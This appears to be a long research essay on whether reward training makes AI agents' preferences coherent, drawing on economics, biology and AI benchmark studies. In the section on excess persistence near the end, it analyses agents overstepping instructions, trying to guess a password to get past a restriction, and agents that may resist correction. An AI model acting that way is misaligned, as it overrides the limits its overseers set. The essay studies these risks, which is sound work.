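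In the notation used earlier, suppose each episode of task *k* uses up an amount C_k of the budget. When the options are fine-grained enough, the best policy for each task maximizes

E[R_k] − λE[C_k]

where λ, the value of one more unit of the budget, is the same in every task. The scale of the rewards now matters too, since tripling the scores in one task would draw more of the budget towards it. If the coding assistant had one computing budget for both its jobs, and its score were the total number of minutes saved, it could no longer get away with paying $4 for a minute in one job while refusing to pay 50 cents in the other. By dropping the expensive minute and buying the cheap one, it would save as much time and have $3.50 left, enough for seven more minutes at 50 cents each.

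But the training algorithm has to connect the overspending with its consequences. If it credits each episode's score only to that episode's actions, and the demonstration job uses up the budget, the algorithm penalizes the accounting job's actions instead. Memory that lasts from one task to the next raises the same problem. An agent that spends ten minutes writing notes for future jobs will score slightly worse on the current one, and it is rewarded for the later benefit only if some score covers both the current and future jobs. Such a score would favour agents that act for results beyond the current job.

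Limited capacity can also force a model's preferences to agree across tasks. Suppose a very small model has room for only one price per minute, and in each job it loses points according to the squared difference between its price and the one that job rewards. If the rewarded prices are $5 and $0.10 and the two jobs are equally common, its best single price is $2.55. If the demonstration job is nine times as common as the other, its best price is $4.51. The model is consistent, but it scores worse than a model with room for two prices. Reward would therefore favour separate prices as soon as there was room for them, and large models surely have room for two numbers. Limited capacity seems more likely to make large models share complicated machinery across tasks, such as ways of making and checking plans, which would make their skills more general without making their preferences agree.

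The assumption that episodes are narrow may matter most for the future. Suppose developers train an agent to run a simulated business for a year and score it on the final bank balance. The sales demonstration and the accounting are now parts of one task, so wasting $3.50 between them lowers the score by $3.50. To get the highest possible score, the agent would have to trade off time, computing and staff at consistent rates, at least insofar as they affect the balance.

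The more often an agent makes a mistake, the more strongly the reward selects against it. Suppose luck alone gives the final balance a standard deviation of $10,000. If the agent wastes $3.50 once a year, it would take about 8 million simulated years to detect the loss in the average balance. If it makes the same mistake 1,000 times a year, it loses $3,500, which would take about eight years to detect. So training on even very broad episodes should remove frequent or expensive inconsistencies long before it removes rare, cheap ones.

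The form of the score also matters. An agent that passes only if the business makes a profit of £1 million should take wild gambles in December if it is behind, and stop pursuing extra profit once it is safely ahead. If the developers train it on many simulated companies, resetting everything after each year, reward gives it a reason to spend consistently within each company, but no reason to care more about one company's profits than another's.

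## What long-lived people and firms show

People raise children, pay off 25-year mortgages and spend whole careers on one scientific problem. Some firms have outlasted several generations of managers. Yet many people give contradictory answers to Allais's lotteries, and departments of the same firm often work against each other. If people and firms can succeed for decades despite this incoherence, finishing long tasks presumably doesn't require fully coherent preferences. Sohl-Dickstein's survey also supports this, but it relies on ratings, which are weaker evidence than measurements of what people and firms choose.

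Incoherence can survive even when something pushes against it, just as people still catch colds even though their immune systems fight them. Evidence that it survives therefore doesn't show that nothing pushes against it.

### How much money a trader could pump from shoppers

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) calculates how much money a trader could extract from grocery shoppers. It uses two years of checkout records, from 1991 to 1993, for 494 households at four supermarkets in a Midwestern American city. It totals each household's food purchases for each of 26 four-week periods.

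The method relies only on what people buy. Suppose cereal costs $3 and coffee $2, and a household buys 10 boxes of cereal and 5 bags of coffee. The next month the prices swap, and it buys 5 boxes of cereal and 10 bags of coffee. It spends $40 each month, but it could have bought the other month's basket for $35. So it seems to prefer the first basket in the first month and the second basket in the next.

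A trader who knew all this could buy each basket at the prices that make it cheap and sell it to the household at the prices that make it expensive. The trader would make $10 on sales of $80, so the "money pump index" for these two months is 12.5%. In general, if a household buys basket *x* at prices *p* and basket *x′* at prices *p′*, and these choices conflict,

index = [ *p*·(*x* − *x′*) + *p′*·(*x′* − *x*) ] / [ *p*·*x* + *p′*·*x′* ]

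where *p*·*x* is the cost of basket *x* at prices *p*. Longer cycles work the same way.

Of the 494 households, 396 made conflicting choices at least once. The index averaged about 6%, or $12.80 a month for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. Very few households had a typical index above 10%.

The trader is fictional, so no household actually lost the $12.80 a month. But a household can waste money without a trader. In the cereal example, if the household's tastes were the same in both months, it must have paid $40 at least once for a basket it liked no better than one it could have bought for $35.

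Some of the 396 households may have been consistent after all. The records list shelf prices, but shoppers paid a different price in about 14% of purchases, mainly because of coupons. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for errors of that size, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that every household was perfectly consistent. Their test is biased towards this result, but they had to assume errors only a fifth as large before it rejected consistency in even 5% of cases.

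They also simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets among foods at random. On average, only three or four of 494 simulated households made conflicting choices, far fewer than among the real households. So passing this kind of test is poor evidence that an agent is pursuing anything.

The results suggest that tastes were fairly stable over time. If a household's tastes differed between summer and winter, its index should be higher when the researchers compare those seasons. But for ice cream, the average index was 1.52% between summer and winter, lower than the 2.16% between winter and spring. Overall, these shoppers look nearly coherent about groceries, and their remaining incoherence cost them little money.

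### Consistency and wealth

Wealth is the closest thing people have to a score on a very long task, since it reflects decisions made over a lifetime. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) tests whether people who choose consistently end up wealthier.

The researchers gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 choices each. Each time, participants divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out one of them, with equal chances. A point cost more in one account than in the other, and the prices changed each time. The researchers then calculated how far they would have to shrink each person's budgets before that person's choices stopped conflicting. The score is the fraction of the budget that remains, so a score of 1 means no conflicts. The household in the cereal example would score 0.875, because its choices conflict until each $40 budget shrinks to $35.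 The average score in the experiment was 0.881.

The researchers had wealth data for some of the households, and their main analysis covered 517 of them. Households had about 18% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Other versions of the analysis gave 15% to 19%. This effect is small compared with the spread of wealth. A quarter of households had less than about €11,000 and a quarter had more than €242,000.

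The result is also only a correlation. People who are careful in an experiment may also be careful with their savings, and that care, rather than their consistency, could be what made them richer. Still, the result counts against the idea that consistency is irrelevant to success over decades.

A perfect score requires much less than maximizing expected utility. Someone who always put everything into the first account would score a perfect 1, even though points there would often cost more without being more likely to pay out. An expected-utility maximizer who cared only about money would treat the two accounts alike. When Choi and colleagues also required this, the average score fell to 0.733.

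If consistency reflects an ability that applies to many kinds of decision, people who are consistent in one setting should also be consistent in others. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the same people's supermarket purchases with their choices in experiments. Consistency in the supermarket didn't correlate with consistency in risky choices. Correlations were moderate between experimental tasks, and low to moderate between types of groceries and between time periods. The researchers suggest that consistency may be a set of separate skills. That fits better with people learning to be consistent in one kind of decision at a time than with success in life making them coherent in general.

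### Whether incoherence costs people anything

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) looked for evidence that incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles on money pumps, none of which showed anyone being exploited repeatedly because of circular preferences. They also found 1,036 articles on preference reversals, in which someone chooses one lottery over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Only four of these tested whether the reversals cost people money, and in those four, trading against people made the reversals rarer or reduced the losses from them. When they asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of harmful incoherence, they received ten and thought only one deserved a closer look.

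They caution that a lack of evidence for costs isn't evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or have found none and not published the result. Finding only four tests in more than a thousand articles seems to show mainly that few people have looked for costs.

There is some direct evidence that more coherent people aren't always more successful. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, about the accuracy of a screening test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's probabilities were consistent with each other and whether they matched the medical evidence. According to Arkes and colleagues, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Arkes and colleagues also describe an experiment with more than 800 people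 in which those who violated expected-utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who didn't.

These findings are compatible with the one about wealth. Consistency may correlate with success because careless decisions cause both inconsistency and losses, but consistency alone doesn't produce success. A coding assistant that always chose the slowest and most expensive host would be perfectly coherent but score terribly.

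### Circular choices that help an animal survive

Natural selection judges an animal on its whole life, so it might seem likely to remove circular choices. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that it can instead favour choices that look circular. Their example, as Arkes and colleagues describe it, is an animal trying to survive the winter. It burns one unit of energy per period and starves if its reserves reach zero. It can store up to 40 units. In each period it feeds in one of the available patches, where it may find two units of food or meet a predator:

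| Patch | Chance of finding food | Chance of death from a predator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | none |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

If its reserves are between 15 and 38 units, the animal does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

C is better than B because it offers more food at the same risk. The other two choices depend on what the animal can do later. If A and C are available, it can feed safely in A and move to C if its reserves run low, because C would refill them quickly. If only A and B are available, B refills them too slowly to serve as a last resort, so the animal has to build up reserves early. If we ignore the predator and the limit on storage, an animal that had 15 units and stayed in B permanently would have about a 5% chance of starving, compared with about one in 14 million in C.

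This is not really a cycle, because choosing A when C is available as insurance has different consequences from choosing A when only B is available. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* makes a similar point about a later paper, *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014). An animal can learn something about its future from the options it sees now, so its best choice can depend on options it doesn't take. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the example of a developer who renovates one house at a time. House B may be a better buy than house A if those are the only two. But renovations take different amounts of time, so with a third house on the market, A may be the best buy.

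An AI agent could look incoherent for the same reason. The coding assistant might sensibly pick a cheap, slow host if it could switch to a fast one in an emergency, and avoid the cheap host otherwise. A researcher who recorded only its choices between pairs of hosts might then find a cycle that costs the company nothing.

At the other extreme, very simple animals can be coherent about a narrow range of things. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that worms choose food as if they were maximizing utility. It also mentions male fruit flies whose choices ranked females from ten inbred strains in a single order without cycles. Fruit flies don't carry out projects lasting decades, so this kind of coherence neither indicates skill at long tasks nor results from it.

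### Firms whose parts value things differently

Firms are a closer match to the coding assistant's inconsistency between jobs, because different managers decide for the same owners. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) cites Swalm's 1966 study of executives as evidence that managers of the same firm often differ considerably in their attitudes to risk. One business unit may therefore reject an investment that another would make.

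This can expose the firm to a money pump even if every manager is perfectly coherent. Suppose one division holds a project with equal chances of gaining $2 million and losing $1 million. Decision analysts define risk tolerance as roughly the largest amount *r* for which someone would accept a 50–50 gamble between winning *r* and losing half of *r*. If the division's manager has a risk tolerance of $1 million and a standard (exponential) utility function, the manager would pay up to about $355,000 to get rid of the project. A manager elsewhere in the firm with the same type of utility function but a risk tolerance of $4 million would pay up to about $225,000 to take it on.

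An outsider could charge the first manager $350,000 to take the project away, then sell it back to the second for $220,000. The firm would have the same project and $570,000 less. Both managers satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but the firm's choices don't fit any single utility function over its own money.

Many managers probably don't maximize expected utility either. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* concludes that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates, which an expected-utility maximizer couldn't ignore.

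According to Smith, some decision analysts advise senior officers to adopt one utility function for the whole firm, perhaps writing it into the corporate charter. This advice would be unnecessary if long-lived firms developed such a function on their own. It is also unclear whose preferences the function should reflect, because managers have a duty to serve the shareholders, who may disagree about risk. If a firm took a gamble only when every shareholder approved, its preferences would be incomplete, like those of Wentworth's committee, where any member can veto a change.

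Richard Cyert and James March described another way for firms to live with conflicting aims in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They saw the firm as a coalition of people who want different things. The production department may want steady output, for example, while the sales department wants to give each customer what they ask for. The firm can avoid trading one goal off against the other by attending to them one at a time. It smooths production when costs are the pressing problem and makes exceptions for customers when complaints are. Since it rarely considers both goals together, it may never notice that its decisions undo one another.

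The coding assistant does something similar when it pays for speed in one job and economizes in another. In both cases, the inconsistency lasts because nobody compares the two decisions. But a firm has a single bank account, so the waste at least reduces its profits.

### One discount rate for unlike divisions

Firms can also lose money by treating different things alike. To compare future income with present costs, a firm uses a discount rate, which should be higher for riskier projects. An income of $1 a year forever is worth $10 today at a rate of 10%, and $12.50 at 8%. Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2015), in *The WACC Fallacy*, cite surveys in which most firms used one rate for everything. (WACC stands for weighted average cost of capital, roughly what a firm pays for the money it raises.)

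A firm might discount every project at 9%, although 8% would be right for its safe division and 10% for its risky one. It would then value any project that pays $1 million a year forever at $11.1 million. In the safe division, such a project is worth $12.5 million, so the firm would give up $500,000 by refusing one that costs $12 million. In the risky division, it is worth only $10 million, so the firm would lose $1 million by accepting one that costs $11 million.

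Krüger and colleagues tested whether real firms do this by studying firms with divisions in more than one industry between 1987 and 2007. Their data included about 23,000 yearly observations of divisions outside a firm's main business. Divisions riskier than the main business invested more than expected, and safer ones invested less. A division whose extra risk should have raised its discount rate by about 1.4 percentage points invested more each year by about 0.6% of its assets, or a tenth of the average level of investment.

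If firms value acquisition targets at their own discount rate, those in safer businesses should pay too much for riskier ones. When the target was riskier than the buyer, the buyer's shares did worse on the announcement. The estimated loss was about 0.8% of the buyer's value, or an average of $16 million per deal.

This mistake is costly, but it isn't clearly a case of incoherent preferences. A firm that discounts everything at 9% ranks all its projects by one formula, so its preferences can't form a cycle, even though the formula doesn't fit its owners' interests. This study is therefore better evidence that costly mistakes survive in large firms than that cyclic preferences do.

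The study also found signs of pressure against the error. The distortion was smaller in divisions that were large compared with the main business, in firms whose divisions differed more in risk, and where the chief executive owned more of the company. It also shrank over time. Krüger and colleagues suggest that managers take the trouble to use the right rates when the benefits are large enough, and that more of them now have the financial training to do so. They admit that the decline could instead reflect a fall in the extra return investors demand for holding shares, which would also make the error less important.

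### What competition removes

The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the early 1950s that competition can select for profitable firms even if their managers don't set out to maximize profit. Alchian pointed out that profitable firms survive whether their profits came from planning, imitation or luck. Friedman argued that firms that don't act as if they were maximizing profit will tend to lose out to those that do. He compared such behavior to that of an expert billiards player, whose shots we can predict by assuming that he solves equations about angles and forces, even though he doesn't.

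Biologists use the same kind of argument. *Irrational choice and the value of information* responds to critics who say animals couldn't carry out the calculations in optimality models. The paper accepts this as a point about how animals decide, but denies that it affects models of the behaviour natural selection has produced.

In this argument, as in Yudkowsky's, an outside process removes losses without anyone having to calculate a utility function. But this argument applies better than his to separate training episodes, because a firm's profit combines the results of all its departments. If an outsider extracts $570,000 from two divisions by exploiting their disagreement about risk, the whole firm loses the money.

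How much inconsistency competition removes depends on the size of the loss it causes and on what rivals do. Suppose a firm's inconsistencies reduce its growth from 10% a year to 9.5%. A rival of the same size that avoids them will be only about 26% larger after 50 years, and differences in luck or product quality could easily outweigh that. If most firms use a single discount rate, a firm that does so is also at little disadvantage. Alchian's version of the argument allows for this, because firms in it need positive profits rather than maximum profits to survive.

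Selection for survival can even work against maximizing average profit. If a firm bet all its money each year, with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it, its money would grow by 20% a year on average, but the firm would have only a 0.6% chance of lasting ten years. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* reports simulations in which decision-makers that weren't risk-neutral could become more competitive as selection grew stronger.

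Competition is therefore a good reason to expect old firms to avoid large, repeated losses that their rivals avoid, but not to expect everything they do to maximize a single utility function.

### How training differs from a life or a firm

The record of people and firms is strong evidence that an agent doesn't need full coherence to finish projects lasting decades. It is much weaker evidence against Grace's claim that there is a force towards coherence, because the discount-rate error shrinks when more is at stake, and people reverse their preferences less once traders exploit them. To judge how far such a force would take a trained agent, we need to consider how training differs from the lives of people and firms.

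One difference between people and trained agents is that agents get far more practice. A person may choose a house twice and a career once, and can't repeat the same month to compare shopping lists. GRPO compares repeated attempts at the same task, and developers can run millions of them. Training should therefore remove many small losses within a task that a person would never notice. This makes trained agents more likely than people to be consistent within the tasks they practise, as long as the score reflects the loss. Practice improves consistency between tasks much less, because GRPO never compares attempts at different tasks.

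Money pumps may be rare among people because a trader has to find someone's circular preferences before exploiting them. Copies of an AI model share weights, so a trader who found a cycle in one copy could exploit all of them. This might make money pumps more common once companies let agents spend money. But the losses would change the model only if its developers trained it on them or replaced it. Training environments contain no such trader unless developers add one, so by default sharing weights doesn't make agents more likely to become coherent. It would if developers trained them against traders that look for cycles.

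For people, becoming coherent also takes effort. Arkes and colleagues point out that someone with *n* beliefs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check for conflicts, which is 499,500 pairs for 1,000 beliefs. Conflicts can also involve longer cycles, and the 26 shopping periods in the supermarket study allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that calculating the average index is computationally hard. Checking whether there are any conflicts at all is much quicker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the economist Herbert Simon's proposal that theories of choice should assume only as much computation as people can do.

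Training spares a model much of this effort. The algorithm can remove a cycle without identifying it, by making actions from low-scoring attempts less likely. The developers pay for the computing, so the model doesn't have to decide whether a repair is worth the effort. Trained agents are therefore more likely than people to become coherent, but again only where incoherence lowers a score. An agent also doesn't have to check every pair of choices if it values everything on a single scale.

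Firms are also incoherent because the people who run them have their own careers and departments to protect. A single model has no competing managers, so training should more easily produce consistent choices within a task. This advantage may disappear across tasks, because different teams of developers may write scores that give different weights to the same things, much as managers in one firm have different attitudes to risk.

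The remaining difference is that people and firms don't start afresh after each task. Someone who overpays for groceries has less left for the mortgage, and a loss in one division leaves less money for the others. Their lives are more like one very long episode than thousands of short ones, so they should be under more pressure to make their choices agree across contexts. Yet consistency in the supermarket doesn't predict consistency in risky choices, and managers in the same firm value risk differently. An agent whose money, time and environment reset after every job is under even less pressure to make its preferences agree from one job to the next.

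## How steadily AI agents hold to a goal within a task

Reward for long tasks should make an agent better at seeing each task through, even if it does nothing to make the agent's preferences consistent from one task to the next. Agents have clearly become better at finishing long tasks, but the reason is less clear. An agent can fail because it abandons its goal, loses track of its progress, or makes an ordinary mistake, and a success rate doesn't separate these.

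### What the time horizons measure

METR's time horizons are the best-known record of the improvement. Kinniment and colleagues updated them in November 2026 with much longer tasks, because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old set. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it in August 2025, about four doublings below GPT-6 Astra.

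METR runs each model six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. The curve it fits to the results has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours and β is 1, the model has a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour one, so even with a horizon of a working week it would still fail one in five day-long tasks.

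The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could become as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, so such errors are a real possibility.

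The trend also applies mainly to work that a program can check. Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. In one, models designed tests of AI systems for METR's own use, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some progress on the design task, where Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" and every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to say much yet about the rate of improvement.

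OpenAI reported a similar gap in everyday work, where its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. The writer and investor Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate how long a real task can be before success falls below 80%. According to Faisal, Naam got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart were roughly 11 hours and 5 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

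None of this is much evidence about whether agents lose their goals, because a model can design a useless test while still pursuing the assigned goal. A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent keeps to its goal for longer. METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people do, partly because they often write a program in one go instead of building it up by trial and error. An agent that does a person's eight-hour job in 40 actions has had fewer chances to drift from the goal than the person had.

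### Why long tasks reward reliability

If we again assume that steps succeed independently and that any mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time.

In this model, small gains in reliability matter much more on long tasks. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% raises the success rate from 90% to 95% on a 10-step task, but from 37% to 61% on a 100-step task. Reward for finishing long tasks should therefore strongly favour reliable steps, even if the agent becomes no more attached to its goal.

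The model leaves out recovery. Programmers usually find the bugs they introduce when a test fails, and so do many agents. If an agent slips on 1% of its steps but repairs nine slips out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. Its success rate on 100 steps is again about 90%, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. An agent that slips a tenth as often but repairs nothing would get about the same outcome reward, even though the two have different skills. To recover, an agent has to compare the state of the work with what it was asked for and head back towards that target. This is plan persistence, which Soares calls wanting.

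Failures aren't independent, either. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a coin flip, six runs would all have come out the same way on only about 3% of tasks. Models are therefore limited in large part by tasks they can't do at all, however steadily they work.

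Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The simple model, in which length causes failures only by giving slips more chances to occur, would not predict this flat stretch either, unless the extra human minutes on those tasks added no steps for the agent.

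Very long runs can also go wrong suddenly. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Chen and colleagues describe capable models making a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it falls into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovers. Because these failures occur in some runs but not others, they would raise a model's error incoherence. The breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's context window was, meaning the amount of text it can take in at once. They look more like a failure to recover than a gradual build-up of small errors.

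### Drift under pressure and by inheritance

Experiments on goal drift measure how far an agent departs from its instructions during a task. Rauno Arike and colleagues built the standard set-up in 2025. It uses the simulated stock portfolio described earlier in connection with Christiano's change-of-goal test. Several of the models they tested drifted. The main cause seemed to be pattern-matching, where an agent continues the patterns in its recent history.

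Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from 2025. An agent had instructions to maximize profit for 30 steps, while emails and news reports urged it to care about the environment. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profitable stocks − money in green stocks) / total budget

An agent with $8 million in profitable stocks and $2 million in green ones has a drift of 0.2. Because the formula depends only on the current portfolio, an agent that strays and then corrects itself can return to a drift of 0.

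GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the study, drifted, but drift in all the newer models stayed at or very near 0 for the whole 30 steps. This is reasonable evidence that the newer models can hold to a clear goal when people argue against it, though 30 steps is short compared with the hundreds an agent may take on a software project.

The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. The researchers gave each model the record of a 30-step run by GPT-4o-mini and let it continue for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the green stocks and generally bought more. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually worked out the goal but had trouble getting the portfolio back in line with it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

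Forgetting is a poor explanation for this, because the original instruction was still in the models' context. They seem to have given it less weight than the history that followed. In this simulation, an agent that drifts receives messages praising its change of direction, so a successor could reasonably conclude that its employers had changed their minds. A human manager who inherited the same portfolio and messages might well ask before selling it.

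To find out what made some models steadier, Menon and colleagues ran a test in which the main instructions called for profit and a user's message immediately afterwards called for lower emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the main instructions every time, which fits their steadiness elsewhere. But Qwen3-235B followed them next most often, despite being one of the models most prone to inherit drift, and the Gemini models usually followed the user. So a habit of putting the main instructions above a user's message doesn't explain why most of the models resisted pressure.

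Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini failed to stick to the profit goal perfectly when the instructions left out that the budget included stocks it already held. When the researchers added this detail, it stuck to the goal consistently. Other models' behavior changed little.

In a second simulation, agents ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first. Most models recovered well from GPT-4o-mini's history, and only Qwen3-235B kept notable drift. The task may be easier because it amounts to sorting a list. Because two fairly similar simulations gave such different results, it would be a mistake to infer that a model has a general tendency to inherit drift.

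### Finishing 50 items but not 100

Agents can fail at a task because it is long, even when every step is easy. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PushBench, a benchmark for studying this problem. An agent might have to find 100 files or pieces of code that fit a description, and a separate program counts the different correct ones it submits. The agent succeeds only if the count reaches the target, so submitting the same item twice or announcing that the job is done doesn't help.

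Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, completed many of the 50-item jobs. At 100 items, they completed only three of nine in each condition.

With only nine jobs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%. The drop could also be due to compounding. If every item carries the same small risk of ruining the job, an agent that completes 58% of 50-item jobs will complete 33% of 100-item jobs. But if the agent had completed eight of nine jobs at 50 items, we would expect it to complete about seven of nine at 100, and a fall to three would suggest that the risk per item rises as the job goes on.

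Cai and colleagues learned more by comparing three versions of the software around the model in simpler agents. The first let the agent stop at any time. The second did not let it stop until it had reached the target. The third also recorded what the agent had submitted and which pages of search results it had seen, removed duplicates, and sent the agent to new pages. With the first version, GPT-5.4 completed 31% of jobs in one framework and 17% in another, where about two thirds of submissions were duplicates. With the second, agents still did not reach large targets reliably. With the third, GPT-5.4 completed 69% and 78% of jobs in the two frameworks, with no duplicate submissions.

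GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model, completed 72% when given a list of past submissions. Most of these failures look like failures of memory, because the list helped a lot and forcing agents to carry on helped little. If the main problem had been weak attachment to the goal, the opposite should have happened.

In a second set of jobs, agents had to make small corrections to data and files, with targets of 3 to 20. Agents of the first two kinds completed none of these jobs. Adding software that tracked the backlog raised the success rate to between 25% and 50%. But the software also returned agents to unfinished items and prompted them to check their edits, so it supplied some of the persistence as well as the memory.

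The larger targets in the search jobs were also harder because agents had fewer steps per item. The budget was 30 steps for 10 items (3 per item) and 180 steps for 100 items (1.8 per item). Some of the agents that failed at 100 items may have run out of steps.

Agents can complete a week's programming and still fail to collect 100 files, but METR wouldn't count the second as a long task. By its definition, 1,000 one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share them out. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. An agent debugging a program can tell what remains to be done from the state of the program, whereas an agent collecting files can't tell which are missing unless somebody keeps a list.

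### Losing the goal or losing what it refers to

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, proposes dividing goal drift into two kinds. In commitment drift, the goal drops out of the agent's later decisions. In binding drift, the agent still has the goal but applies it to the wrong thing. Suppose someone asks the coding assistant to fix the login page on a company's test server. If it is rewriting the documentation 200 steps later, that is commitment drift. If it is still working on a login page, but on the server that customers use, that is binding drift.

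The two assistants need different remedies. A reminder of the goal could help the first. The second already has the goal of fixing the login page, so a reminder might only make it work harder on the wrong server. It needs a reliable record of which server the request was about.

Arjmandi tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. Ordinary code stored each agent's plan and kept track of the objects in the game. When he switched off the stored plan, the rate at which agents abandoned their plans rose from 0 to 1, while the rate at which they acted on the wrong object stayed at 0.

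This result is weaker than it sounds. With the stored plan switched off, he compared the agent's actions with the plan the full system would have made, but the agent never saw that plan and so was unlikely to follow it. The comparison also covers only one game, and only two of the three runs gave a usable abandonment score. The other half of the distinction went untested, because the code prevented the agent from acting on the wrong object with its reminders on or off. No agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs, so the results don't show that holding to a plan led to success.

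The distinction still helps in interpreting the other experiments. An agent that announces it has finished after 60 of 100 items may have given up the goal, or it may have miscounted. An agent that submits the same file five times is still pursuing the goal but has lost track of its progress. This is close to binding drift, except that the agent has lost the record of its own work rather than the identity of an object. The agents that inherited a drifting portfolio don't fit neatly into either category. Some of them knew the goal and which stocks served it, but still failed to sell the others.

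### Persisting too long

Plan persistence includes dropping a goal when there is good reason to. An agent that carries on regardless, or works around a restriction that is in its way, is too persistent, which is the opposite of drift. In October 2026 OpenAI named excess persistence as a possible explanation for cases in which its agents had overstepped their instructions, but it did not conclude that this was the cause.

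Pass-or-fail reward can easily produce this. Suppose the coding assistant finds that it can't complete a job without a password it doesn't have. If it stops and says so, it scores 0. If it keeps looking for a way in, it has perhaps a 2% chance of passing the tests and scoring 1. Unless the score also penalizes extra steps or harm done on the way, stopping is never better. If developers gave 0.2 for a correct report that the job can't be done, an agent trying to maximize its score would stop once its chance of success fell below 20%.

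If an agent guesses the password in one of eight attempts and stops honestly in the others, GRPO will make guessing more likely and stopping less likely. With enough training on tasks like this, the agent might learn that it should always try to overcome obstacles.

Studies of drift can count this failure as a success. In the emergency-room simulation, each critically ill patient has a 20% chance of dying at every step, so one who waits five steps has about a one-in-three chance of surviving. An agent that still keeps insured patients at the front gets a perfect score for resisting drift, while one that moves the dying patients up scores worse. Most people would hope that the first agent would at least object. Menon and colleagues warn more generally that agents that resist drift may also resist correction, and that agents' current inability to hold steadily to a goal limits the harm they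 could do through deception.

PushBench similarly treats a question to the user as premature stopping if the agent asks it before reaching the target. That is reasonable when enough items exist to reach the target. But if a user asked for 100 files and only 90 existed, an agent that refused to stop would waste its whole budget, and asking the user what to do would be right.

### What reward can take credit for

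None of these studies compares the same model before and after training on long tasks. They compare finished products, which also differ in size, training data, and how long they reason. METR chooses different software for different models, too.

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that reward matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review report that credits reinforcement learning for gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as in choosing a new direction for research. Agents have improved most where developers can most easily reward them, as we would expect if reward were responsible. But tasks that need judgment may also be harder for reasons unrelated to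 reward.

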